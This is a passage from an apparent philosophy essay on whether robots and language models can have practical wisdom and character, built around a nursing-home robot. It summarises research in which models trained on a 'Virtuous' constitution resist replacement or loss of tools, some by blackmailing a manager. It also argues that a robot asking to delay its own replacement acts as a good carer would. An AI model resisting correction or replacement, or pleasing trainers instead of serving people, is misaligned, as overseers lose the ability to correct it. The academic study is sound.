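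There is good reason to think overhearing a robot's inner speech could teach judgement. If Vygotsky was right that children turn adults' guidance into talk with themselves, a trainee who hears "What's for lunch? Are her hands steady?" every day for a month might start asking herself the same questions. If so, the robot should voice questions more often than conclusions, because "What's for lunch?" is worth asking even on days when "use a butter knife" is bad advice. The same mechanism could also teach bad habits. After a month with the Pepper of 2021, a trainee might ask herself what etiquette requires whenever she picked up a napkin.

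### Losing the habit of judging

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI could instead erode people's practical wisdom by taking over the everyday decisions in which they exercise it. Yang, who disagrees with them, summarizes their argument as follows. The distinctive function of human beings is to use reason well, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of this. People develop virtues by exercising their reason over a long time, and exercising those virtues is both part of a happy life and a means to it. So when machines decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, they deprive people of an activity through which they become and stay good.

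The argument holds even if the machines decide well. Eisikovits and Feldman ask what would still be worrying about AI if its decisions became fairer than ours. For example, a tablet might show staff each morning which cutlery each resident may have, and be right more often than the staff were. The residents would be safer. But after five years in which nobody on the ward had to decide who could have a knife, nobody would be much good at it when the tablet broke down or a resident arrived whom it had not assessed.

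Many people doubt that human beings have a function in the way a knife does. They can still accept the practical part of the argument, which relies only on Aristotle's point that people acquire good judgement by practising it. They would then weigh the loss against the benefit of safer lunches. For someone who shares Aristotle's view of happiness, the loss is much bigger, because judging well is part of what makes the carer's own life go well.

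Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, propose a "principle of epistemic heed": people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying attention to what a superintelligent system says whenever they can. For example, a carer heeds the robot if its remark prompts her to look at Mrs Keane's hands and decide for herself whether to lay a butter knife. If she lays the knife because the robot said so, she is deferring to it.

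Yang goes further and claims that working with artificial moral agents could improve people's practical wisdom. One reason is that machines can take over routine work. In Yang's example, a hospital committee is deciding who should receive an organ. A machine compiles the medical records, finds inconsistencies and calculates each patient's chances of survival, which leaves the committee more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a life against its quality. The other reason is that people learn from disagreement. If the machine disagrees with the committee, the members have to work out who is mistaken, which gives them practice in judging regardless of the answer.

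Yang argues that a machine without feelings cannot bear responsibility, and that punishing it would be like kicking a rock that rolled downhill and hurt somebody. The people involved therefore remain answerable for the decision, which gives them a strong incentive to keep thinking rather than simply accept the machine's recommendation.

Yang also argues that errors compound over successive judgements. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time gets five judgements in a row right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), and ten in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. Yang concludes that a machine would need to be right about 99.99 per cent of the time before anyone could trust it to decide alone. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects one along the way. It also applies to people. A carer who is right 90 per cent of the time would get through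 ten judgements without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time, so the calculation is no reason to prefer her to the machine, though it is a reason for them to check each other.

The argument from responsibility is better, but it shows only that people have a reason to keep thinking, and people often fail to do what they have reason to do. A driver is responsible for where the car goes and may still follow the satnav down a farm track. Yang considers a similar objection, using the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of someone who comes home tired, knows that a walk would be refreshing, and sits down with the television and a beer. Yang replies that moral decisions have higher stakes than how to spend an evening. That may be true of decisions about organ transplants, but most of a carer's decisions are about cutlery, baths and bedtimes, and no single one seems important enough to argue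 with a machine about at the end of a long shift. Responsibility might even encourage her to defer, since she could defend her decision to a manager by saying that she followed the recommendation.

Yang also accepts that people may learn to judge partly through routine tasks, and would keep children from relying too much on machines while trusting adults to stay engaged. But a trainee carer is an adult who is still learning. Laying tables is routine work, and it is also how she finds out that Mrs Keane dislikes being the only one without a knife. Russo (2026) argues in *Implementing Wisdom* that machine learning can help people understand and use practical judgement, but only if they have cultivated their own wisdom in the meantime. A carer with thirty years of good practice would probably benefit from a robot that thinks aloud, but a trainee, who needs more help, could come to depend on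 it.

Yang thinks a verbal explanation is enough to address the worry that people can't see how a machine reaches its conclusions, and notes that language models can already give one. But the models that Chen and colleagues tested often left out the hint that had changed their answer, so Yang's conclusion is too hasty. Carefully examining an unfaithful explanation gives a committee practice in judgement, but the committee isn't examining what produced the recommendation.

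The effect depends on how people use the machines, so neither side can settle the matter by describing the machines alone. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, treat it as a question of design. They take seriously the risk that moral advice from machines will leave people less skilled, and try to identify when such advice improves them instead.

The disagreement Yang describes requires the carer to have a view of her own, and she may never form one if the robot thinks aloud while she is still looking at the table. The robot could instead wait until she has chosen a knife, then say what it would have asked. But if she has missed something dangerous, it would have to speak up at once.

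A nursing home could test this with new trainees. On one ward, the robot would think aloud before the trainees decided what to do; on another, it would do so afterwards; and a third ward would have no robot. After six months, the home would switch the robots off and watch how the trainees on each ward managed lunch. If the trainees who had worked with a robot did worse than those who hadn't, Eisikovits and Feldman would be right about that robot. If they did better, especially with residents the robot had never mentioned, the robot would have taught them something.

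## Character, feeling and acting for the right reasons

A trainee could learn from a robot to ask what is for lunch, but use the answer only to work out how much trouble the meal will be. Aristotle would call her clever rather than practically wise, because he thinks good deliberation starts from a good end, and that only a person of good character reliably has one. If the same is true of robots, it isn't enough for a robot to choose the butter knife, since the helper who tells Mrs Keane that her knife is in the wash might make the same choice when it suited him.

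### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

In 2022 the philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued that AI systems can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous, at least with present or foreseeable technology. Their argument goes roughly like this:

> A virtuous agent does the right thing with the right feelings and in the right way, which means acting for the right reasons and judging the circumstances well. AI systems have no feelings, do not act for the right reasons, and lack the practical wisdom to judge circumstances. They are therefore not virtuous, however well they behave.

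Constantinescu and Crisp take it as obvious that AI has no feelings. They expect opponents to object that requiring feelings holds machines to a human standard, so they put feelings aside and try to show that robots also fail the other requirements.

Constantinescu and Crisp imagine a child in the path of a car. A person might push her clear on purpose, or a stone rolling down a hill might knock her clear by accident. They think a robot that had worked out what to do from a broad aim, such as protecting children, would be more like the person than the stone. But according to Aristotle, to act virtuously an agent must know what it is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unshakeable character. Constantinescu and Crisp allow that AI may meet the first two conditions now or soon, but deny that it can meet the third, because character shows itself over a whole life.

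Constantinescu and Crisp hold that a good person doesn't have to check her motives each time. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* quotes them as saying that such people's reasons are "integrated or embedded in their way of being". A merely self-controlled carer lays the butter knife while wishing she could get on with the other tables, whereas a virtuous carer is glad to lay it. A machine reaches the same result by calculating from its training data, which Constantinescu and Crisp do not count as ethical deliberation. They also think that judging circumstances well requires a conception of a good life, which people form by living one, and that a machine could have at most an apparent, "functional" phronesis.

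Constantinescu and Crisp's concession about action is hard to reconcile with what they say about reasons. If a robot can choose to spare Mrs Keane embarrassment for its own sake, it already has what we usually mean by the right reason, and so does the self-controlled carer. She lacks gladness, but that is a feeling, and they had agreed to leave feelings out. Their case therefore depends on feelings more than it appears to. *Driving phronesis* argues more directly that artificial agents cannot act for the right reasons because they lack felt experience.

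The condition about character is harder to assess. A person of firm character keeps good ends in view when circumstances change or when a bad end would be more convenient. A robot that follows an etiquette chart, always putting the knife to the right of the plate, is consistent but doesn't have character in this sense. Whether a machine could have it is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it.

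### The soldier with no reason

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. They first argued that moral judgement cannot be codified, which leaves them with the same difficulty about machines that learn. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) raises this objection and adds that engineers might one day copy a human brain in silicon without writing down any moral principles.

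Purves and his co-authors also argue, without relying on codifiability, that it would be wrong to use an autonomous weapon even if its decisions were as good as a soldier's, because it would merely conform to morality. They compare it to a sociopath who fights by the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations, and to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most of us would be uneasy about an army sending either man to war, even if his conduct was faultless. On their account, acting for a reason requires having some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action, and they think a machine has no such attitudes. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, locates the problem in a machine's inability to understand the value of human life.

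Purves and his co-authors do not call for an absolute ban, because they accept that other considerations could outweigh this one. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that cannot act for moral reasons but selects the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean fifteen more mistakes for every hundred targets, which is a lot to accept in order to have somebody with good reasons pull the trigger.

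The comparison also assumes a soldier who acts for the right reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act ideally, and defends using weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason over troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Similarly, a nursing-home robot with no reasons of its own will never refuse Mrs Keane a knife because she has annoyed it, as a human carer might.

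The argument was about life-and-death decisions, so it gives little reason to keep a robot from laying tables. But Mrs Keane's daughter might still feel uneasy about a robot that looks after her mother without having any reason to.

### Two robots at lunch

Two hypothetical robots work in different nursing homes. At a lunch of fish, each puts a round-ended butter knife at every place and says nothing about yesterday's accident. One robot's designers built it to look after the residents, while the other's built it to keep complaints down. The second robot has learned that relatives write letters of complaint when residents are humiliated.

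Constantinescu and Crisp's argument implies that neither robot is virtuous, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's implies that neither acts for a reason. Both arguments may be right, but they don't distinguish between the two robots, and the daughter would badly want to know which one her mother was getting.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but they didn't stay away for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour in the same way, but they don't settle whether it acts for any reason of its own.

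Even so, the explanations for the two robots differ. Suppose the daughter moves to Australia and stops writing letters, and Mrs Keane now forgets every slight before the meal ends. A robot that cares about residents would go on laying the butter knives. A robot that avoids complaints would no longer gain anything by laying them, and might leave Mrs Keane without a knife as the safest way to avoid an accident report. Staff could discover this difference without first deciding whether machines have minds.

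Someone who agrees with Constantinescu and Crisp could reply that this is still only a difference in behaviour, observed over more lunches. In a home where every unkindness led to a complaint, the two robots might never behave differently. We would still distinguish between two human carers in that home, because a person who acts kindly only to avoid complaints isn't kind.

But the robots would also differ inside. One would be tracking how Mrs Keane is doing, and the other would be predicting letters. A functional account of motive can count this as a difference because it covers what a state does within the system as well as the final result. This separates it from the "ethical behaviourism" that *Driving phronesis* criticises, on which only outward performance matters. On a functional account, a robot acts out of concern for Mrs Keane if its picture of her welfare guides what it notices,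 which options it considers and when it changes its mind.

### What feelings are for

We can apply the same approach to feelings by asking what they do for the carer. Her sympathy draws her attention to Mrs Keane's face, makes her get up when she would rather sit down, and leaves her uncomfortable if lunch goes badly, so that she does better the next day. A machine might use other mechanisms to do each of these things. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes this argument about guilt. A military robot that tells friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, so it should be able to interpret people's blame and correct the error in response. A state that made the robot do this would serve much of the function of guilt, whether or not it felt like anything.

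The standard for a functional emotion is generous but still demanding. In the 2026 experiment, Pepper announced that it was annoyed, but the announcement made no difference to where it put the plate, so its annoyance does not count even as a functional emotion.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. Constantinescu and Crisp go further and describe artificial agents without moral motivation as artificial psychopaths. The comparison suits the robot that avoids complaints, which would treat Mrs Keane badly whenever it could get away with it, but it suits the other robot less well. Psychopaths are dangerous because they want things for themselves and other people's suffering does not hold them back. A robot that feels nothing, but whose only aim at lunch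 is for Mrs Keane to eat well and without shame, has no competing desires to restrain. Constantinescu and Crisp note that AI systems are never moody or vengeful, though they consider this a shortcoming because it means the systems have no character.

The functional account leaves out part of what Mrs Keane gets from a good carer, which is the knowledge that somebody minds whether she eats. The wife in Williams's example wanted more than to be rescued, and a daughter might reasonably want more for her mother than the right knife. If the robot feels nothing, it can't give Mrs Keane that knowledge, however good its judgement. This is a strong reason to keep human carers in nursing homes, but it doesn't show that the robot judges badly.

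### Clockwork courage

Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, defends the idea of virtuous robots against two objections that together seem to rule them out. On Hursthouse's account, people need the virtues to flourish. A robot has no happiness to aim at, so it seemingly can't have virtues. It could be an excellent tool, as a hammer can, without being ethically excellent. But if a robot did have a happiness of its own, building it for a fixed job would look like slavery. Ryan Tonkens gives the example of a robotic clown that is kind to its audience, is generous to its colleagues and even invents new acts, but whose owners would never allow it to resign.

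Okamoto replies that robots need "virtual virtues". Like human virtues, these are traits that make their possessor excellent at its function, but they aim at the well-being of the people the robot affects, not the robot's own happiness. A robot can therefore have them without having any happiness, and nobody wrongs it by giving it a job.

This is a good reply to both objections, but Okamoto is too willing to accept appearances. He thinks it may be enough for a robot to seem virtuous to the people who assess it, and the robot that avoids complaints would easily pass that test. He also requires that a robot's virtues enable it to judge well in every situation it meets. This is a better test, because the robot would fail it once Mrs Keane's daughter stopped writing letters.

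*Virtues for AI* likewise argues that AI systems need artificial virtues designed for them, because their structure and capacities are so unlike ours. That seems right for some virtues. A robot that never gets irritated doesn't need the patience that Mrs Keane's carer needs to deal with a fourth request in ten minutes. It may have more need of a virtue people rarely have to think about, such as not sounding more certain than it is.

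Virtue might also be a matter of degree. *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* (2020) proposes placing AI systems on a scale based on the stages by which people acquire virtue. A system would move up as it gained capacities such as perception, imagination and foresight, and as it came to understand the real situations its numbers represent. Hursthouse's nice adolescent would be partway up the scale, and so perhaps would a robot that means well by Mrs Keane but cuts up her food in front of everyone.

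Constantinescu and Crisp agree that virtue comes in degrees, but they say that someone who doesn't yet meet the conditions is only trying to become virtuous. A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for deciding which robot to buy. But a single number for a machine's stage of development would hide the fact that machines don't develop in the human order. A child is upset by other children's tears long before she can say anything sensible about dignity, while a language model can write a good page about dignity and may never be upset by anything.

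### A constitution for a chatbot

Engineers used to give machines moral rules or train them on approved examples. The AI company Anthropic now also tries to give its language model, Claude, a character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures with guiding it through good judgement and sound values applied to each case. Anthropic mostly chooses judgement, and says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". An earlier version was a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to exercise good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. Annas expects the same of someone learning a skill from a teacher.

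Lawfare calls the document "Aristotelian to its core". Its main author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, told Valentine (2026) in an interview, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that we should teach models to be good the same way we teach people. But she also said it was important at present for models to be very responsive to human oversight. Aristotle put no such condition on practical wisdom in adults, though he would have expected something like it from the young.

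A reader of *Listing the Virtues from Claude's Constitution* objects that Claude's training has the structure of rule-following, whatever the constitution says about virtue. The designers specify the right traits and then condition the model to display them. That description is fair, but it also fits much of human upbringing. A child made to say thank you to her grandmother is following a rule, and Aristotle thinks she may become grateful by doing so.

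More worryingly, the training might produce the wrong one of our two robots. If trainers reward a model for each lunch they approve of, a model that has come to care about residents will get the reward, and so will one that has learned what trainers like to see. Both would do equally well throughout training. Stenseke's agents, which learned from praise, had a simple version of this problem. A written constitution can describe the intended character, but only the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations will show which character it has. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution.

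### Five hundred examples of good behaviour

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested how far a trained character extends beyond its training. They started with Mistral-7B, a small language model they had trained to be helpful but not to be safe. They then wrote four constitutions. One was based on judging actions by their consequences, one on duty, and one on Aristotelian virtue. The fourth, called Subordinate, described an agent that accepts human authority and exists to serve human ends.

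The training followed a method called constitutional AI. A model with no safety training answers a question such as whether morning or night is the better time to rob a shop. Another model, given the constitution, criticises the answer and rewrites it. The researchers then train the first model on the question and the rewritten answer. Each model in the study learned from 1,000 examples, half about being helpful and half about being safe.

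The 500 safety examples covered many kinds of harm for four of the models, one per constitution. For eight others, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation, so that they could test the models on kinds of harm absent from their training.

After narrow training, on only harassment or illegal acts, models became safer across HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, including on the kinds of harm the researchers had filtered out. The models also came to reflect the outlook of their constitution. Those trained on the consequentialist one, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. How well this worked varied with the constitution, and the constitutions that did best after broad training did not always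 do best after narrow training.

This looks more like character than a list of separate habits. A child who has learned not to bully does not need a separate lesson on every other way of hurting people. Del Pinal and colleagues explain it with the theory that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and later training mostly selects one of them. On this theory, a few hundred examples are enough because the model can already imitate the character.

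But if so little training can select a good character, a little further training might replace it. The researchers took their idea from earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task made it behave badly in general. By contrast, a carer with thirty years of good practice does not turn cruel after a bad week. The trained characters are broad, as Aristotle thought virtue was, but they are not yet firm and unshakeable.

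The test of outlook is also weak evidence about motives. It checks whether a model would say, for instance, that it strives to develop virtues such as honesty and compassion. Both of our robots would say so, but one would do it to avoid complaints.

### Where virtue looked dangerous

In a companion study, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) examined models' actions as well as their statements. They compared a Virtuous constitution, a Subordinate one and a Generic one, which mixed principles of helpfulness and harmlessness. They based the Virtuous constitution on Aristotle's account of how rational agents flourish, so its values include excellence, honesty and justice but also autonomy, dignity and a sense of one's own worth. They based the Subordinate constitution on his notorious account of the natural slave. They trained versions of Mistral-7B and of two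 larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

| Test | What the model faced | Which did worse, Virtuous or Subordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 779 statements about power, wealth, self-improvement and independence from oversight | Virtuous |
| Pressure | 50 conversations in which someone presses it to give up a resource or some freedom to act | Virtuous |
| Planned change | 240 scenarios in which it reads in staff emails that it will lose tools, need approval or be replaced | Virtuous |
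| Harmful requests | HarmBench | Subordinate |
| Harmful work | Workplace scenarios that push it towards unsafe behaviour | Subordinate |

Before any safety training, the small model gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of the HarmBench requests and risky answers to 64.7 per cent of the statements, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers further trained a model that had already had Generic training. More Virtuous examples made its answers to the statements riskier without making it less safe on HarmBench. More Subordinate examples made its answers to the statements less risky but made it less safe on HarmBench. More Generic examples did not significantly change how risky its answers to the statements were.

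The results for the Subordinate models are easy to believe, because a robot that obeys people in authority will obey bad ones too. If the nervous supervisor orders it to refuse Mrs Keane her knife in front of everyone, it will. Del Pinal and colleagues make a strong case that obedience is not a safe substitute for good character.

Existential risk normally refers to threats to humanity's survival or its future, but their claim about the Virtuous models uses the term for dispositions that would increase an AI system's autonomy and its potential to control people if the system were extremely capable. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure what such a system would ultimately want, and that it might decide to let people flourish. They also say that if the danger is someone using AI to make biological weapons, Virtuous models would probably be safer, because they refuse such requests.

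The scoring is also broad. In the scenarios about planned changes, a model counts as acting against the decision whether it blackmails a manager or only argues or asks for reconsideration. Suppose a nursing home plans to replace its robot, and the robot writes to the manager, "The new model doesn't know that Mrs Keane can't manage lamb chops with a butter knife. Could you wait a week?" That message would count towards the same score as a threat to publish the manager's private emails, though a good carer would write it. In the conversations, the reasons for giving something up ranged from arbitrary to fairly well justified, and a sensible agent should resist some of the arbitrary ones. A breakdown by type of resistance would be much more informative than the overall rate.

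The Virtuous constitution also made some of these results likely from the start. It includes autonomy and self-worth, which would lead models trained on it to value their independence. Del Pinal and colleagues would reply that they took these values from Aristotle, and that an agent without them could not flourish. Okamoto drops this concern with the agent's own flourishing. Okamoto's virtual virtues aim only at the good of other people, so a robot that had them would have no projects of its own to protect. Nobody in these studies trained a model on a constitution of that kind, which would require honesty, courage and good judgement in the service of others, but not obedience.

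A new carer with excellent judgement still lets the ward manager check her work, because the manager cannot yet know how good her judgement is. She can see the reason for this herself, and accepting it doesn't make her a slave. A virtuous and practically wise machine would have better reasons than she does to accept correction, because it would know that its training might have gone wrong in ways it cannot detect. Askell's request that models be responsive to oversight for now can be read as an appeal to these reasons, though a model that complied only until it felt sure of itself would be no safer.

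The Generic models also make the choice look less stark. They were about as safe as the Virtuous models on HarmBench and gave fewer risky answers to the statements. Based on those two tests, someone who cared only about safety would choose the Generic constitution. A dilemma would arise only for someone who also cared about the welfare of the AI system.

The study still supports the worry that an agent that is confident of its own goodness and resists interference becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, even if it is usually right. A robot trying only to serve Mrs Keane's interests might lock away the steak knives permanently and refuse to return them even when the carer told it about the lamb chops.

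### Deliberation without character

The robot that avoids complaints can do most of what people have asked of a deliberating machine. It watches Mrs Keane's face because an unhappy face predicts a letter of complaint. It thinks of using the butter knife. It can also make a vague goal specific, by working out whether a sigh counts as a complaint and whether one furious letter is worse than three mild ones. It could do all this aloud, by asking itself well-chosen questions. None of it would make the robot wiser, because better deliberation would only make it better at avoiding complaints.

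Without character, even subtle deliberation is therefore only cleverness. The robot that looks after Mrs Keane has something more if it keeps looking after her when nobody is watching and when it would be easier not to. Aristotle would still not call it virtuous, since it takes no pleasure in acting well. But a stable concern for her good might be enough for the functional equivalent that Sullins wants, and nobody has shown that the robot would have to feel that concern.

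The robot's designers chose its good ends, but that doesn't mean the ends aren't its own, since the carer didn't choose her upbringing either. The more important difference between them is how easily someone else could change their ends. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a hostile one by editing a single line of code, and the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a modest amount of bad training can do something similar to a language model. A nursing home that relies on the robot's character therefore also relies on everyone who can retrain it.

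## When to call a robot morally competent

Suppose the manager of Mrs Keane's nursing home has to decide whether to leave a robot alone with twelve residents at lunch. The robot has to be morally competent, which means it can reliably recognise, weigh and act on moral considerations. Producing the right answer sometimes isn't enough. But the robot doesn't have to be as wise as Mrs Keane's carer, because the manager leaves ordinary, decent staff in charge every day.

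*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A robot that lays out butter knives only because they are in the top drawer performs well when lunch is fish, but it isn't showing moral competence.

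Competence is also different from responsibility. The helper who refused Mrs Keane a knife in front of the whole table acted incompetently, but he is still to blame. A robot might handle lunch well and still never be a proper target of blame, if Yang is right that punishing a machine is like kicking a rock.

### The parts of moral competence

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz divide human moral competence into parts that a robot might also need. Their *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) lists four: norms and the language to discuss them, moral cognition and feeling, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Their *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015) lists five because it counts norms and vocabulary separately. In the 2021 experiment, Pepper had some of each part, though often not much.

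| Part | Mrs Keane's carer | Pepper in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Residents should be safe, and nobody should be shamed at table | An etiquette chart |
| Moral vocabulary | Can talk about dignity, blame and apology | Can announce a breach of etiquette |
| Moral judgement and feeling | Sees that the refusal at supper was unkind, and minds | Detects that a request doesn't match the chart |
| Decision and action | Lays butter knives for everyone | Asks for confirmation and obeys a yes |
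| Moral communication | Explains herself, listens to objections and apologises | Explains the conflict aloud but understands only yes or no |

Inner dialogue contributes most to the last row, because a person can hear where the conflict came from. A robot whose inner speech comes from a language model also does much better on vocabulary and can answer an objection. But the manager most needs judgement and action. A carer who notices Mrs Keane's shame but struggles to talk about it is more competent than an articulate carer who doesn't notice. A robot that talks well about dignity may make it harder to see that judgement and action are missing.

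Communication is still part of moral competence, because people correct one another by talking. A carer who can't take in a colleague's complaint about how they handled supper will probably make the same mistake at breakfast.

### Agency without a mind

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They assess agency at a "level of abstraction", a chosen set of observable features. At that level, an agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules it acts on). It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm.

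The robot with the fixed etiquette chart fails because it cannot adapt, but one that changed its habits according to how much Mrs Keane ate would pass. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which is being the source of a good or bad action, from responsibility, which requires intentions and other mental states, so they do not conclude that anyone should blame a robot that passes. We can identify a rescue dog as the source of a good deed without supposing that it understands morality. If a robot does harm that no human intended, staff can likewise identify it as the source, then modify it or switch it off.

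This is useful after an accident, but it doesn't help the manager choose a robot. A robot that had learned to tell Mrs Keane that her knife was in the wash would be as much a moral agent as one that had learned to lay butter knives. The classification also depends on what the observer can see. A nurse sees the robot's habits change from week to week, while an engineer who can see the learning procedure may find that the same program has run throughout. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and can reply that people would also stop looking like agents to someone who saw only their chemistry. That is a fair defence of their concept of agency, but competence requires more than agency in their sense.

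### Standing behind a judgement

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) thinks the whole project rests on a mistaken picture of ethics. His paper *Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, for whom an ethical question is more personal than a problem whose solution anyone could look up. Two people may decide the same dilemma differently without either being wrong, and we take a person's moral advice seriously partly because of how they have lived. When an old nurse says that a little danger is worth it to eat with one's friends, her colleagues can see from how she has treated people that she knows what she is talking about. A machine could produce the same sentence, but it has not lived such a life, so on Sparrow's view it cannot stand behind its words.

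*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) adds an argument from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language. For Brandom, asserting something is an action for which the speaker can be held responsible. If the carer tells the evening shift that Mrs Keane is safe with a butter knife, and she isn't, they can ask the carer why she said so. If machines cannot be responsible, a robot that speaks the same sentence has not given testimony. The same would apply to inner speech, so nobody would be making a commitment when Pepper says that it prefers to follow its partner's desire, even though it sounds as if somebody is.

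The best reply is that we rely on many things that aren't responsible for the information they provide. A thermometer, for example, can be right about a fever every time. Similarly, a robot might be very good at noticing when a resident is ashamed, while the nursing home is responsible for what the robot does, much as a hospital is responsible for its equipment.

Sparrow answers that we can check a thermometer against other thermometers, and ultimately against boiling water, but we have no such standard for shame. The only check on the robot is the judgement of people who, unlike the robot, stand behind what they say. This seems right, and it is a reason to have a named member of staff who answers for the robot's decisions. But a robot that needs this check might still judge well, as some trainees do even though somebody with more authority has to check their judgement.

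### Should anyone build one?

In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the reasons given for building artificial moral agents and found none convincing. They argued that a machine can work where moral questions arise without having to answer them. Preventing injuries is mostly a matter of safe design, and people can keep robots without moral judgement out of settings that are too complicated for them. The two called for a moratorium on selling robots with supposed moral reasoning until somebody could justify making them. In Mrs Keane's nursing home, a robot might carry the trays while the carer lays the knives, which is cheap and safe and leaves the decision to somebody who can make it.

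Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in 2020 that the case for artificial moral agents depends on the context, and that their benefits could sometimes justify building them. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that neither side argues from a particular ethical tradition. They argue from an Aristotelian one, in which a machine's operations are more like making a product than like voluntary action. On that view, van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right, but for a deeper reason than the ones they gave.

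In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more practical answer to the case against building moral agents. He argues that a general-purpose agent will meet too many kinds of situation for anyone to list rules in advance, and that people can't review every decision without losing much of the benefit of having the agent. He accepts that designers could avoid the problem by limiting what their systems do, but thinks this would give up a lot of value and become harder as the systems improve.

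Limiting the robot's job may not keep it out of morally difficult situations either. Mrs Keane can still ask the tray-carrying robot for a knife, and if it rolls past without answering, she will be humiliated again. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that it should fetch the carer. That would be the sensible design for most homes, provided the robot also fetches the carer when Mrs Keane puts down her fork without asking for anything.

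### What people see in a robot

The people in the dining room will form their own impressions of Pepper, whatever philosophers decide. In 2020 Johanna Seibt and colleagues introduced the term "sociomorphing" for perceiving a robot's actual, non-human social capacities. They contrast it with anthropomorphising, or projecting human capacities onto something that lacks them. A resident who waits for Pepper to finish speaking may be sociomorphing, because Pepper does take turns in conversation, in its own limited way, but she is anthropomorphising if she thinks Pepper has grown fond of her.

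The distinction shows that someone can treat a robot socially without being confused, contrary to a common assumption. *Getting comfortable with robots*, a 2024 panel that included Sullins, Chella and Vallor, discussed sociomorphing alongside inner speech and artificial phronesis, and proposed that access to a robot's inner speech lets people understand their interactions with it more accurately. This could well be true of Pepper, because someone who hears it ask itself what etiquette requires learns that it follows etiquette, and has less reason to suppose that it cares about them.

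But people's impressions can't settle whether a robot is competent. To the resident, noticing a real capacity may feel exactly like imagining one. In the experiments with Pepper, people tended to find the version that talked to itself more intelligent, although both versions worked from the same chart. A real social capacity also doesn't have to be a moral one, as with the helper who has excellent social skills but lies about the wash.

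Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive that it has norms, a moral vocabulary and at least one of the other three parts. People might therefore accept a robot that talks fluently about right and wrong, even if it never notices anyone's distress. Malle and Scheutz are interested in when such attributions would be justified, which requires checking that the robot has the abilities people perceive in it.

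People can be impressed by a machine's moral reasoning without mistaking it for a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), participants rated a language model's moral evaluations more highly than those written by people, but could still tell which were the machine's. Other studies found that many people prefer AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university who worked on the Google DeepMind proposal, says that "you can perform well but not understand".

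### Deriving a precept, ranking a list

Researchers have therefore tried to test the reasoning itself. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for artificial moral assistants, which are systems meant to help people deliberate without deciding for them. The benchmark divides moral reasoning into two steps. The first is to derive a precept for the situation from an abstract value. For example, a carer might start from "care" and arrive at "she should eat unhurt and on the same footing as her neighbours". The second is to check whether an action's consequences would satisfy that precept. The first step closely resembles what Russell calls making an indeterminate end determinate, which was most of the difficulty with Mrs Keane's knife.

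Each model first marked arguments that GPT-4o models had written, and the researchers compared its marks with those of human judges. It then wrote arguments of its own, which a small language model trained on the human marks graded as good or bad. The overall score combines the two:

> score = ½ × marking + ½ × writing − 10 × (average marking error ÷ 1.5)

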